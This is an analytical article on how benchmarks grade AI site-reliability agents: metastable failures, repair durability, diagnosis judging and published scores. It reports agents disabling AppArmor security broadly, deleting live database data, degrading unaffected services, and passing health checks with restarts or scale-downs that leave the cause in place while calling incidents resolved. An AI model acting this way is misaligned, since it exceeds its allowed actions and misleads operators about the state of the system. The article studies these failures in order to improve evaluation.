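After a metastable failure, a system can pass every health test and still be vulnerable to another outage from a single traffic surge. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30 new ones. A client resends its request every four steps until it gets an answer.

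Whether the server recovers depends on how long a surge lasts. For a rough calculation, suppose the server can handle 35 requests per step and arrivals double from 30 to 60. The queue then grows by 25 requests a step. After four steps it holds about 100, and once arrivals return to 30, the server clears it in about 20 steps. If the surge lasts eight steps, the queue passes 140 requests, which is four steps of work. Clients then wait so long that they send each request at least twice, so 30 new requests per step become 60 or more, and the server never catches up. Much of its work is answering repeats of requests it has already served.

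In simulations, a small surge caused a brief disruption, while a larger one left a backlog that kept growing after the arrival rate had returned to normal. In a simulation from *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue was still full 600 seconds after the load had dropped.

Restarting the server and dropping its queue would end the overload. Health tests would then pass until the next long surge, since 30 requests would be arriving and the server can handle 35. Farahbakhsh and colleagues therefore distinguish the metastable failure, which is the overload, from the metastable fault, which is the way clients and server react to each other. In their model, the failure disappears if clients wait longer after each failed try. Serving original requests before retries works even better, because it avoids the extra waiting. At normal load, a system with either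 change would pass the same tests as one that an agent has only restarted.

SREGym's metastable problems pair a bad application setting with a hidden resource limit, so correcting the setting alone doesn't end the failure. Clark and colleagues report that agents reliably found the setting, which shows up in request traces and the deployment's configuration, but almost never found the limit. In the one run where Codex found the limit, it blamed the limit for the whole failure and dismissed the bad setting as a side effect.

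When agents restored the service anyway, by correcting the setting and restarting, the limit probably remained. Whether the service would fail again depends on how much traffic it can handle within the limit, and a reading at one traffic level can't show that.

An early reading is also misleading because the restart empties the queue, so even a badly configured system answers quickly for a while. The check therefore has to continue taking measurements after the first good reading. It should also measure more than delays and errors, because not every metastable failure looks like an overload. For example, Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

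Other repairs stop working after a while even without a surge. In an illustrative example from Microsoft's documentation for its commercial SRE agent, a service's memory use starts climbing at 1:30 a.m. and reaches 94% by 3:47. The agent has a record of a restart resolving a similar incident in January, so it restarts the service, confirms that memory use has fallen to 42%, and reports the incident resolved. If the climb began at 42% and resumed at the same steady rate, memory use would be back at 94% soon after 6:00. The January incident is evidence that a restart helps but may not prevent a recurrence. The agent can open a work item for someone to find the cause, but it doesn't in this example.

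### Changes that the next deployment overwrites

Many companies keep a service's intended configuration in files, and each release applies those files to the live system. If an agent edits only the live system, the files stay unchanged and the next release can undo the fix.

In this constructed example, a developer writes the wrong target port, 9999, into the configuration file for user-service and releases it. At 14:00 an agent changes the live port to 9090. Users can post again, and the fix passes a check that reads the port and publishes a test post. At 16:00 another developer releases an unrelated change. The release tool applies the whole file, which still contains port 9999, and the outage returns.

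Agents often make live edits of this kind. In SREGym, 39–41% of Stratus's state-changing commands were "patch" commands, which edit objects in the running cluster. Such edits are a natural way to repair a fault that the injector also put directly into the cluster. In that case, redeploying from the original files would remove the fault rather than undo the repair.

SRE-Marathon is closer to production because its faulty updates go through a release process. Tian and colleagues give the same credit for rolling back to the previous version as for correcting the code. A rollback is often the best first response, but in a real company the defective code would still be in the repository, and the next release could deploy it again.

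Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, test directly whether repairs last. They gave 18 combinations of agent and model 12 tasks on databases, storage clusters and other infrastructure, with three attempts at each task. After the agent finished, their checks fell into three groups:

| What the checks test | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The system works now | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
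| The repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| No leftovers remain from the incident or deployment | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

These groups cover different mixes of tasks, so the figures don't show what share of working repairs later failed. The low cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. In one, agents almost always left a marker showing the incident as open, which is untidy but wouldn't hurt users. The 31 failed durability checks are more worrying. An agent can fail such a check by changing a network setting in the running system without saving it, so the old value returns after a restart.

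### Damage to other services

One *InfraBench* task recreates an incident at a university computing centre. Staff had rebuilt a server, and its new identity didn't match the one in a registry of trusted machines, so clients couldn't fetch their data. Some agents corrected the mismatch but made another machine unreachable. A check of the registry alone would have accepted this repair. Gao and colleagues caught the damage by trying to fetch data through the whole system.

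Restarts can cause similar damage. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) let a model of roughly GPT-4's ability execute its fixes directly on Social Network. On average, 25.6% of the services that the fault had not affected were degraded afterwards. The figure rose to 35% in the memory-leak scenario because a restart disrupted three downstream services. The study covers five faults and an old class of model, so it is weak evidence of how often today's agents cause such damage.

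The first of SRE-Marathon's two measures of harm is intervention risk, the share of an agent's changes that fall outside the affected services. ReAct with GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest, at 0.349.

The second measure compares users' experience with a run on the same fault schedule in which nobody acts:

degradation level = D(agent) / D(no action) × 100%

D is the number of requests that fail or take too long. If 9,000 requests degrade when nobody acts and 11,250 degrade when an agent acts, the level is 125%, and users would have been better off without the agent. Each result below is the average of three runs, one on each of three applications.

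| Method | With Kimi K2.5 | With GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | 150.5% | 93.5% |
| COCA | 132.3% | 87.6% |
| Codex | 131.7% | 85.6% |
| OpsMem | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Code | 103.1% | 80.7% |
| OpenSRE | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| Orbit | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| Keep-agent | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| ReAct | 86.9% | 100.8% |

Runbook, the script that uses no model, had a level of 111.0%. In total, seven of the 19 results are worse than inaction.

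RAG, the worst case, is a simple baseline. At each call it collects some telemetry and prompts the model once for a plan, which a program then carries out as written. The model can't investigate further or see the effect of one step before choosing the next.

Some of the variation is noise. Orbit never changed anything in the system, yet its levels were 92.8% and 98.6% instead of 100%. OpsMem's three runs with Kimi K2.5 had a level of 124.3%, although it made only five changes in them. One very bad change could explain that, but so could ordinary differences between runs, especially as Tian and colleagues recorded only one no-action run for each comparison. A level of 103% is therefore weak evidence of harm. RAG's 150.5% is much stronger evidence, though it would be more convincing with repeated runs.

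An agent can also stay within the affected services and still do harm. With Kimi K2.5, RAG had an intervention risk of 0.015, but it made 47% of its 68 changes to services with no active fault of their own. Those changes can't fully explain the harm, because Keep-agent had a similar share, 46% of 69 changes, and a level of 92.1%.

Lower degradation doesn't imply repair either. With GPT-5.6 Luna, OpsMem and Claude Code had the two lowest levels of degradation, but neither repaired any faults in those runs. They may have reduced the harm in ways that don't count under the repair rule, or the runs may simply have gone better.

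### Health bought with security, data or capacity

Agents can also restore a service by giving up something that the health check doesn't measure.

**Security.** In *InfraBench*, two agent configurations were installing a storage system on seven machines when they were blocked by AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what programs may do. Only one AppArmor profile was causing the problem, but the agents disabled the protection broadly. Other attempts fixed the specific problem. This was an installation task, but an agent trying to end an outage quickly could take the same shortcut.

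Some agents deleted live data from Cassandra, a database that keeps copies on several machines, or wiped a machine so that it would rejoin the group. The group can then look healthy even if the deleted copy held recent changes that the others lacked. In another task, agents had to recover a database from its log of recent writes. Just opening the database before copying the log could destroy the records they needed. Of the 18 configurations, 13 made this kind of mistake at least once.

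**Capacity.** In a constructed example, a service has eight pods that can each handle 100 requests a second. The pods open too many database connections, and the database starts refusing new ones. An agent reduces the service to three pods, which stops the errors. The check passes because three pods can handle the test traffic of 250 requests a second. Production traffic reaches 600 requests a second at its daily peak, and the three pods can handle only half of that.

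Gao and colleagues used a language model to review 16,511 recorded commands for dangerous actions. They report three destructive file operations and two security bypasses. Such actions may be rare, but even one matters if it deletes the last copy of something. The review was incomplete, so it can't give a reliable rate.

Some products block the most obviously dangerous actions. Microsoft's agent, for example, can't run delete commands or any command for the company's password and key store. Neither restriction would prevent the capacity problem above.

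### Undoing changes that raise severity

Stratus has a more general defence, which is to undo any repair attempt that raises its severity score, μ. Chen, Pan and colleagues call the rule transactional no-regression. They prove that between attempts, severity never exceeds its initial level, b. The argument has four steps:

1. At the start, severity is b.
2. Reading telemetry doesn't change the system, so severity stays the same.
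3. Stratus keeps a repair attempt only if severity is no higher afterwards than before.
4. Otherwise Stratus restores the earlier state, and severity returns to its earlier value.

In an example from the Stratus paper, an attempted fix stops a service, installs a bad image and starts three new pods. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so Stratus undoes the attempt and severity returns to 15. Stratus records the affected objects before each change so that it can restore them in reverse order. It rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

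The guarantee rests on three assumptions.

Stratus lets only one of its own agents change the system at a time, but Kubernetes, engineers and release tools also change a production system. Severity can therefore rise while Stratus is only reading, which breaks the second step of the proof. A new fault could also occur during a good repair and raise the score, causing Stratus to undo the repair.

Undoing an attempt must restore the earlier state exactly, but restoring a deployment's settings doesn't recall an email or refund a customer whom the service charged twice.

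Stratus limits each attempt to 20 commands. This restricts how long an attempt can run before Stratus measures severity again, but a single command can do a great deal of damage.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the states before and after an attempt. Users still experience the severity of 30 in between. SRE-Marathon's degradation measure would count requests that failed during that time.

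The rule also doesn't protect anything the score leaves out. Disabling AppArmor might not change the number of alerts, service-level violations or unhealthy machines, in which case the rule would allow it. Wiping a database machine could even lower severity if the machine then rejoined the group.

A weighted sum also lets an improvement in one measure offset a loss in another. With all weights set to 1, a change that clears four alerts but causes one new service-level violation lowers severity from 4 to 1, so Stratus would keep it. Adding security, data and spare capacity to the score would cover more kinds of harm, but somebody would have to decide how many cleared alerts offset one lost record. Rejecting any change that causes certain losses, whatever else it improves, would be safer.

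### Tests for lasting repairs

Several further tests could catch these repairs, at a cost:

| Test | What it can catch | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A longer watch | Leaks and failures that return by themselves | It takes machine time |
| Replayed peak load | Too little capacity, or retries that get out of control | The testbed must be able to carry the load |
| Redeployment from source | Live edits that nobody saved | The fault must be in the source too |
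| Comparison with the configuration before the fault | Disabled protections, extra permissions, missing pods | Some differences are legitimate repairs |
| Repeated injection | Repairs that ended the failure but left its cause | It needs a trigger separate from the fault |

A longer watch is the simplest to add. Ten extra minutes for each of the 540 runs that SREGym needs per pairing of agent and model would add 90 hours. It would still miss most relapses that depend on a rare event. If a sufficiently large surge arrives at random about once a day, the chance of seeing one in ten minutes is

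1 − e^(−10/1440) ≈ 0.7%

Watching for an hour raises this to only about 4%.

Replaying the surge is far more efficient than waiting for another one. The grader first needs to run the same load on an undamaged copy of the application. If that copy fails too, the test measures the limits of the testbed rather than the quality of the repair. Gao and colleagues plan to use this kind of replay in future tasks, including one where a growing workload uses up the network addresses available for pods. The agent would have to redesign how the system allocates addresses, because restoring a few pods wouldn't prevent another shortage.

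Redeployment needs more preparation. To use it for the wrong-port fault, the testbed builder has to put the wrong port, 9999, in the source configuration and let the agent edit that file. If the source still contains the correct port, 9090, redeployment repairs the fault by itself, and an agent that did nothing would pass.

Comparing configurations is easy because the testbed can save a copy before it injects the fault. But requiring an exact match would reject valid repairs, such as making user-service listen on port 9999. The builder can instead list what must stay unchanged, such as security settings, permissions and the minimum number of pods. A configuration file doesn't show whether users' data has survived, so the grader should also write test records before the fault and read them back afterwards.

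Repeated injection suits only some faults. Changing the port to 9999 again would break even a perfect repair. In the hotel booking problem, however, the grader can repeat the brief shortage of processing power without restoring the bad settings. Fu and colleagues already repeat triggers in *Incident-Arena*. Repeating a trigger more than once is worthwhile when the outcome varies. If a poor repair fails half the time, one repetition catches 50% of such repairs and three independent repetitions catch 87.5%.

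Of these tests, the comparison should run first because it changes nothing, and redeployment should run last because it may erase evidence of what the agent did.

### From 41 services to thousands

Train Ticket, the largest application in these testbeds, has about 40 microservices (Clark and colleagues count 40, Tian and colleagues 41). Companies such as Uber, Netflix and Meta commonly run thousands. A grader can test every service in Train Ticket after a repair, but at a large company there may be nobody who knows all the services that depend on the one the agent changed.

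The testbeds also simplify the physical setup. The two sites in SRE-Marathon's main experiments share one machine, so they can't reproduce every way real sites fail independently.

Retries multiply along a chain of services. If three layers each try a failing call up to four times, one user request can become 4³, or 64, calls to the bottom service, and with five layers it can become 1,024. A fix that survives peak load in a small application may therefore fail in a larger one with the same retry settings.

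## Grading the diagnosis together with the fix

A mitigation check tests only the system, so an agent can pass without knowing what was wrong. An agent that restarts pods until the errors stop may end an outage by luck, but it is unlikely to guess port 9999 on user-service as the fault. Many testbeds therefore also ask the agent to explain the fault.

*Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes an SREGym fault that shows what an explanation adds to a fix. Pods of nginx-thrift, a part of Social Network, kept running out of memory. Their deployment allowed each pod 256 MiB, but a webhook (a program that can alter a pod's settings as Kubernetes creates it) cut this to 16 MiB. An agent that saw only the memory errors might raise the limit in the deployment, but the webhook could cut it again. The agent might also turn away some traffic, which could keep the pods alive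 while a check ran. An agent that names the webhook before changing anything has found what a lasting repair needs to address.

To use such an explanation as evidence, a grader has to decide whether it describes the same fault as the answer key.

### Matching labels

AIOpsLab compares labels exactly, so an agent passes the localization task for the wrong-port fault only if it answers "user-service". Root-cause analysis also uses labels, for the system layer and the type of fault. Chen and colleagues let agents submit a list of suspects for localization, and they report scores for the first suspect and for the first three. The ReAct agent had the right service among its first three in 69% of problems, but put it first in only 54%.

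Exact matching takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, but the labels can overlap. Chen and colleagues list misconfiguration and operation error as separate fault types, and an engineer who enters the wrong port number has arguably produced both. Clark and colleagues found that agents often gave correct answers that failed because they didn't match the expected label. *Cloud-OpsBench* avoids most arguments about wording by giving the agent a list of the allowed components and fault types. This turns the diagnosis into a multiple-choice question, which is easier to guess.

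Jha and colleagues also use exact matching for ITBench's main diagnosis score, but they add a partial score called Normalized Topology-Aware Matching (NTAM). NTAM uses a map of the system that connects related components, such as a deployment and its pods. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the closer the agent's answer is to the true component on the map. Naming a component with few connections earns more, because it narrows the search further. Naming too many or too few components lowers the score. Jha and colleagues apply NTAM both to the root cause and to the whole chain of components between the fault and the alert.

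For the wrong-port fault, NTAM would give some credit to an agent that blamed compose-post-service, which calls user-service, while exact matching would give none. Partial credit helps developers compare agents that rarely get the full answer. GPT-4o named the exact root cause in only 13.8% of runs but averaged 0.39 on NTAM. But such a near miss is weak evidence of a repair, because an agent that worked on compose-post-service would leave the port wrong.

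NTAM also scores only the location of the fault. When IBM released ITBench, the benchmark couldn't automatically grade a written description of what was wrong at that location. Clark and colleagues object that NTAM requires someone to annotate in detail how each failure spreads, which they consider error-prone and too much work for a large benchmark.

### Nine questions for a language model

In SREGym a second language model, the judge, compares the agent's plain-language diagnosis with the correct description. It answers nine yes-or-no questions, with supporting evidence and a confidence level for each. The questions fall into three groups:

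| Group | What the three questions ask |
|---|---|
| Localization | Does the diagnosis name the component where the fault began? Does it separate that component from those that failed as a result? Does it avoid naming a healthy component as the origin? |
| Characterization | Does it identify the same mechanism? Does it give concrete details, such as the wrong port number? Does it avoid naming an unrelated type of fault? |
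| Scope | Does it avoid blaming uninvolved components? Does it include all the components involved? Does it describe the impact correctly? |

The score is

S = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

where each s is the share of "yes" answers in one group. Because the groups have equal weight, S is just the number of "yes" answers divided by nine. The pass mark is 7/9. Su and colleagues use the same questions with a threshold of 0.70, which comes to the same thing, since six "yes" answers give 0.67 and seven give 0.78.

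Clark and colleagues chose this pass mark so that a diagnosis fails if it misses a whole group. The group scores also show where an agent went wrong. On the bad-disk problem, none of the runs without noise earned more than two "yes" answers, and none earned any for characterization.

A vague diagnosis could still pass. Suppose an agent writes that user-service is misconfigured, so compose-post-service can't reach it and posts fail. This should earn all three points for localization and all three for scope. The agent loses two points for characterization because it doesn't mention a port, but earns one for not naming an unrelated type of fault, which brings the total to seven. Benchmark designers who want to use the diagnosis as evidence for a particular repair could make the question about the mechanism compulsory.

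### Does the judge agree with an expert?

Clark and colleagues tested their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 diagnoses that a human expert had labelled independently. They also gave the same diagnoses to two other models.

| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and the expert | 95% | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 and the expert | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 and the expert | 85% | 0.70 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 | 91% | 0.82 |
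| Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 0.94 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge kept its overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. The correction matters most when nearly all diagnoses are right or nearly all are wrong. If 90% of diagnoses were wrong, a judge that failed everything would agree with the expert 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero. The published figures for SREGym's sample imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so kappa for Sonnet 4.6 is (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90.

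This is a good result for a judge of free text. With only 100 samples, though, the true agreement could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%, and the single expert who labelled them may have made mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 also powers two of the agent configurations it grades. The agreement figures pool the sampled diagnoses, so they can't be used to check whether Sonnet 4.6 is more lenient towards diagnoses it wrote itself.

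GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 agree with each other much more than either agrees with the expert, so they probably share some mistakes. Clark and colleagues take the two models' close agreement as a sign that the checklist matters more than the choice of judge, but replacing Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 would change 12 of the 100 verdicts, which is enough to reorder agents with similar scores. Su and colleagues have since used another judge, GPT-6 Astra, and the kappa of 0.90 doesn't apply to it.

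### Right answers without the evidence

Grading only the answer, however accurately, can't show whether the agent worked it out or guessed. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace faults in data systems, calls a correct answer without supporting evidence a "lucky guess". It cites a similar finding from *OpenRCA 2.0*, a benchmark that uses telemetry from microservices.

*Cloud-OpsBench* checks for this by comparing the agent's tool calls with a list of milestones, the facts an investigator needs to establish. In one case, users report failed payments on Train Ticket because a database accepts only reads. To support its diagnosis well, an agent would look up what the payment service depends on, find the order service, and read in its logs that the database had rejected writes. The benchmark accepts different orders of steps and different evidence for the same fact, and it ignores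 the agent's explanation of its reasoning.

GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of all Train Ticket cases. No model correctly diagnosed more than 78% of the Online Boutique cases or 68% of the Train Ticket cases, so at least two in five of GPT-5's correct diagnoses lacked some of the required evidence.

Not all of these were guesses, since experienced engineers also skip steps when a symptom is familiar, and a milestone list can require more confirmation than a case needs. But a correct label is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

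### Repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis

Because SREGym's agents submit a diagnosis before their repair, Clark and colleagues could compare repair rates after right and wrong diagnoses. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 61.5% of incidents correctly. It repaired 89.2% of those and, by coincidence, 61.5% of the rest. Over its 270 runs, the percentages correspond to these counts:

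| | Repaired | Not repaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 148 | 18 | 166 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 64 | 40 | 104 |

Stratus's repair success rate is 78.5%, and 23.7 percentage points of that come from the 64 repairs it made after a wrong diagnosis. For the other agents without noise, such repairs account for between 10 and 15 points.

Errors by the judge can't explain most of this. If it was wrong 5% of the time, it misjudged about 14 of the 270 diagnoses. Even if all 14 were correct diagnoses that the judge marked wrong, and Stratus repaired every one of those incidents, about 50 repairs would still have followed a wrong diagnosis.

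Clark and colleagues give two explanations. Sometimes an agent recognises a symptom and applies a remedy that usually works, without understanding the cause. At other times it sees that the failure persists, drops its first theory and tries another.

Stratus's behaviour fits the second explanation well. During repair, it averaged 3.82 attempts and 66 commands to inspect the system after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 attempts and 17 commands after a right one. With Kimi K2.5, it made hardly any extra attempts after a wrong diagnosis (1.90 compared with 1.79) and repaired only 21.7% of those incidents. Kimi K2.5 is also a weaker model in these tests, so persistence probably explains only part of the difference.

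A repair can be valid even when the diagnosis was scored wrong. The diagnosis score records what the agent believed before it started the repair, and the agent may have found the real cause later. If the mitigation check then confirms that the fault is gone and the service works, the repair is as good as any other. Jha and colleagues also found real incidents that engineers had mitigated without identifying the root cause.

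One ITBench run is much more doubtful. The real fault corrupted web requests, but an agent using Llama 3.3 70B blamed a memory limit on the email service. The agent increased the service from one pod to two, and the alert cleared. Under ITBench's rule, the outage still counted as mitigated, even though the agent hadn't dealt with the corruption.

#### Does a right diagnosis lead to a repair?

Across SREGym's agents, repair rates were 25 to 46 percentage points lower after a wrong diagnosis. Clark and colleagues conclude that diagnosis helps to guide repair. That is plausible, but difficult problems could also make both tasks fail. Their results for three groups of problems allow a rough test. These counts, worked out from the published percentages, are again for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 without noise:

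| Problems | Repaired after a right diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ported from AIOpsLab and ITBench | 65 of 72 (90%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| New problems with similar failures | 76 of 81 (94%) | 28 of 48 (58%) |
| Failures unique to SREGym | 7 of 13 (54%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The gap remains in the first two groups, so differences in difficulty between groups don't fully explain it. Problems within a group also vary in difficulty, which could explain some of it. The gap disappears among the failures unique to SREGym, but 39 runs are too few to show that it really reverses.

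The metastable failures may be part of the reason, because agents sometimes restored the service without identifying both causes. In those runs, the failed diagnosis was a useful sign that the repair was probably incomplete.

Finding the cause of an outage doesn't guarantee a repair. In one ITBench scenario, GPT-4o identified the root cause in most of its runs, but none of the tested agents ever repaired the fault.

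### Staged credit in the Marathon-Score

Faults overlap in SRE-Marathon, so an agent first has to work out which alerts belong together. Tian and colleagues give each fault up to three points' worth of credit, for grouping its alerts, locating it and repairing it:

Marathon-Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × average over all faults of [ (a + ab + abc) / 3 ]

For each fault, a is 1 if the agent grouped it correctly, b is 1 if the agent located it, and c is 1 if the agent repaired it while it was still active; each is 0 otherwise. The value of d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden action at any time in the run. The terms are multiplied, so a repair counts only if the agent also grouped the fault correctly and located it.

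Suppose a run has ten faults. The agent groups six correctly, locates three of those six, and repairs one of those three. Its score is

100 × (6 + 3 + 1) / (3 × 10) = 33.3

A forbidden attempt halves this to 16.7. The penalty applies only once, so a second forbidden attempt costs nothing more.

A fault counts as grouped only if an incident in the agent's report contains at least one of the fault's alerts. The scorer matches each incident with at most one fault, so an agent can't get full marks by putting every alert into a single incident. To locate the fault, the agent must name the exact service and the artifact responsible, such as an image or a setting.

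Tian and colleagues check these names against a table of accepted aliases. They acknowledge that an agent gets no credit if it describes the right cause in other words. However, this check always gives the same verdict on a recorded run. SREGym accepts more ways of describing a fault, but its scores can change with the judge.

The order of the stages has a large effect on the score. With Kimi K2.5, OpenSRE located 20% of the faults but grouped only 9.3% correctly, so most of its correct locations earned no credit and it scored 3.7. Orbit, using the same model, located and repaired none but scored 25.6 because it grouped 76.8% of the faults. Ordinary program code does Orbit's grouping before the model sees the alerts, so the model contributed nothing to that score.

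A repair can also earn no credit if the agent fails another stage. In six short runs with five faults each, ReAct had until the end of each run to fix every fault. It repaired 15 of the 30 faults but completed all three stages for only five, so the other ten repairs added nothing to its score.

### Repair alone, both together, or credit in stages

The following constructed example compares three ways of scoring ten faults. Under "both required", the agent gets no credit for a fault unless it both locates and repairs it.

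| What the agent does | Repair alone | Both required | Staged credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups all ten, then stops | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Groups and locates all ten, repairs none | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Groups all ten, locates none, repairs eight | 80 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Completes all stages for four, misses six | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Scoring only the repair measures what matters most to users during an outage. But the score then depends entirely on the mitigation check, so an agent gets full credit whenever the check passes a fix that didn't work.

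Requiring both a correct diagnosis and a successful repair filters out many lucky repairs, but it treats Stratus's 64 repairs after a wrong diagnosis the same as its 40 runs with a wrong diagnosis and no repair. It can also change which agent ranks first. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 beats Claude Code on repair alone, 78.5% to 75.6%, but loses 54.8% to 60.7% when both are required.

Joint scoring is particularly unfair to agents that act in an emergency before they know the cause. An engineer might move traffic away from a failing site within two minutes and find the cause the next morning. Google's guidance recommends this order, but a benchmark that requires the cause first would record a failure. A correct diagnosis also doesn't rule out a false pass. An agent could correctly report that a pod is losing packets, restart it, and pass because the injector fails to track the replacement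 pod.

Staged credit is more informative when agents rarely finish a repair, because it shows developers where the agents get stuck. But if the credit is combined into a single number, an agent that only writes reports can score the same as one that ends eight outages out of ten. Giving separate credit for repair, whether or not the agent named the cause, would fix this.

The table of four outcomes for Stratus is more useful than any combined score for judging whether a recovery was a real repair. A benchmark could improve on it by requiring a second diagnosis after the repair. An agent that fixed the fault before understanding it would then get credit for both the repair and the diagnosis. If the service is healthy but the second diagnosis is still wrong, a person should review what the agent changed.

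## What the scores show and how far to trust them

Published results from 2026 range from under 3% of faults repaired on SRE-Marathon to 100% on a short version of SREGym. Some of that range comes from newer models, and much of the rest comes from differences in what the agent has to do on each benchmark. Several of the scores are based on fewer than 20 problems.

### Early results, 2025

In AIOpsLab's first experiments, the best of four agents repaired six of 11 outages (54.55%). Later that year, Stratus, using GPT-4o, repaired nine of 13 (69.2%) on the same testbed.

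ITBench's scores were much lower. Its preprint reported that agents resolved 13.8% of SRE scenarios, while Jha and colleagues reported 11.4% in the conference version. The 13.8% figure is also the share of runs in which GPT-4o named the exact root cause, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing. Stratus passed half of the ITBench problems it tried, but eight of its nine passes came from restarts.

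All of these agents used models that newer ones have long since replaced, so the figures are mainly useful as history.

### SREGym, May 2026

Clark and colleagues tested four pairings of agent and model on SREGym's 90 problems, with three runs per problem in each condition.

| Agent and model | Repaired, no noise | Repaired, noise | Diagnosed and repaired, no noise | Diagnosed and repaired, noise |
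|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. Stratus's repair rate was 38 percentage points higher with Sonnet 4.6 than with Kimi K2.5, while Stratus and Claude Code differed by only three points when both used Sonnet 4.6 without noise.

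#### Noise

Noise made every pairing worse at diagnosis, but it substantially reduced repairs only for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6. The 30-minute limit probably caused part of that drop. Clark and colleagues found that Stratus often ran out of time under noise. After a wrong diagnosis, it made an average of 1.61 repair attempts, down from 3.82 without noise, so it lost most of the retries that usually let it recover.

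Agents can also misdiagnose a fault when there is no noise. In one SREGym problem, the fault is an invalid password on a database, and the service that depends on the database crashes because it can't log in. Agents often blamed the service's low memory limit, although they had seen a basic network check succeed and the login fail. In one run, the agent named the password as a possible cause several times but still blamed the memory limit.

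Production noise is also more varied than SREGym's. Clark and colleagues list unusual traffic, partial network failures and slow exhaustion of resources among the disturbances they don't yet simulate.

#### New kinds of failure

Clark and colleagues also split the 90 problems by origin. For runs without noise, each cell below gives the share of problems repaired, then the share both diagnosed and repaired.

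| Agent and model | Ported from older testbeds (34) | New, with similar failures (43) | Failures unique to SREGym (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% / 63.7% | 80.6% / 58.9% | 59.0% / 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.6% / 60.8% | 79.1% / 70.5% | 74.4% / 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66.7% / 57.8% | 68.2% / 61.2% | 41.0% / 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 46.1% / 27.5% | 44.2% / 32.6% | 12.8% / 10.3% |

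The combined rate falls sharply for every pairing in the last column, which includes the metastable failures and the bad disk, but Claude Code's repair rate hardly changes. It repaired the system in 29 of 39 runs there, and 18 of those repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Some of those 18 may be restarts that left a resource limit in place, so a pass in this column is weaker evidence of a repaired system than a pass in any other.

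### SRE-Marathon, September 2026

Tian and colleagues compared ten methods on SRE-Marathon. Nine of them use an AI model, and each of these ran once with Kimi K2.5 and once with GPT-5.6 Luna on each of the three applications. The tenth is Runbook, the script that calls no model. Each run has about 60 faults. A selection of the results:

| Method and model | Alerts grouped | Fault located | Repaired while active | Score out of 100 |
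|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 14.3 |

No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the testbed removed them. Runbook's 2.4% is about four faults across three runs, and ReAct's 0.6% is a single fault. Only Keep-agent took a fault through all three stages, and it did so three times in total.

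The best score, 41.3, therefore comes almost entirely from grouping alerts and naming causes, and much of it doesn't come from the model. Keep-agent groups alerts with the rule engine of Keep, an open-source alert manager, then makes one model call to propose causes and repairs. The RAG baseline makes the same kind of call but relies on the model to group the alerts. With Kimi K2.5, RAG scores 23.5, so grouping alerts with fixed rules added about 18 points.

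### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Tian and colleagues attribute SREGym's high scores to a "substantially simplified model of production operations". That is fair, since SREGym gives the agent one incident at a time and notifies it of each. But SRE-Marathon is also harsher than most production work in some respects, so its 2.4% shouldn't be read as the share of real outages that agents can fix.

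**Models.** The cheaper models in SRE-Marathon can't explain most of the gap, because Kimi K2.5 was tested on both benchmarks. It repaired 40.4% of outages with Stratus on SREGym and at most 2.3% with any agent on SRE-Marathon. Nobody ran Stratus on SRE-Marathon, so these results also come from different agents.

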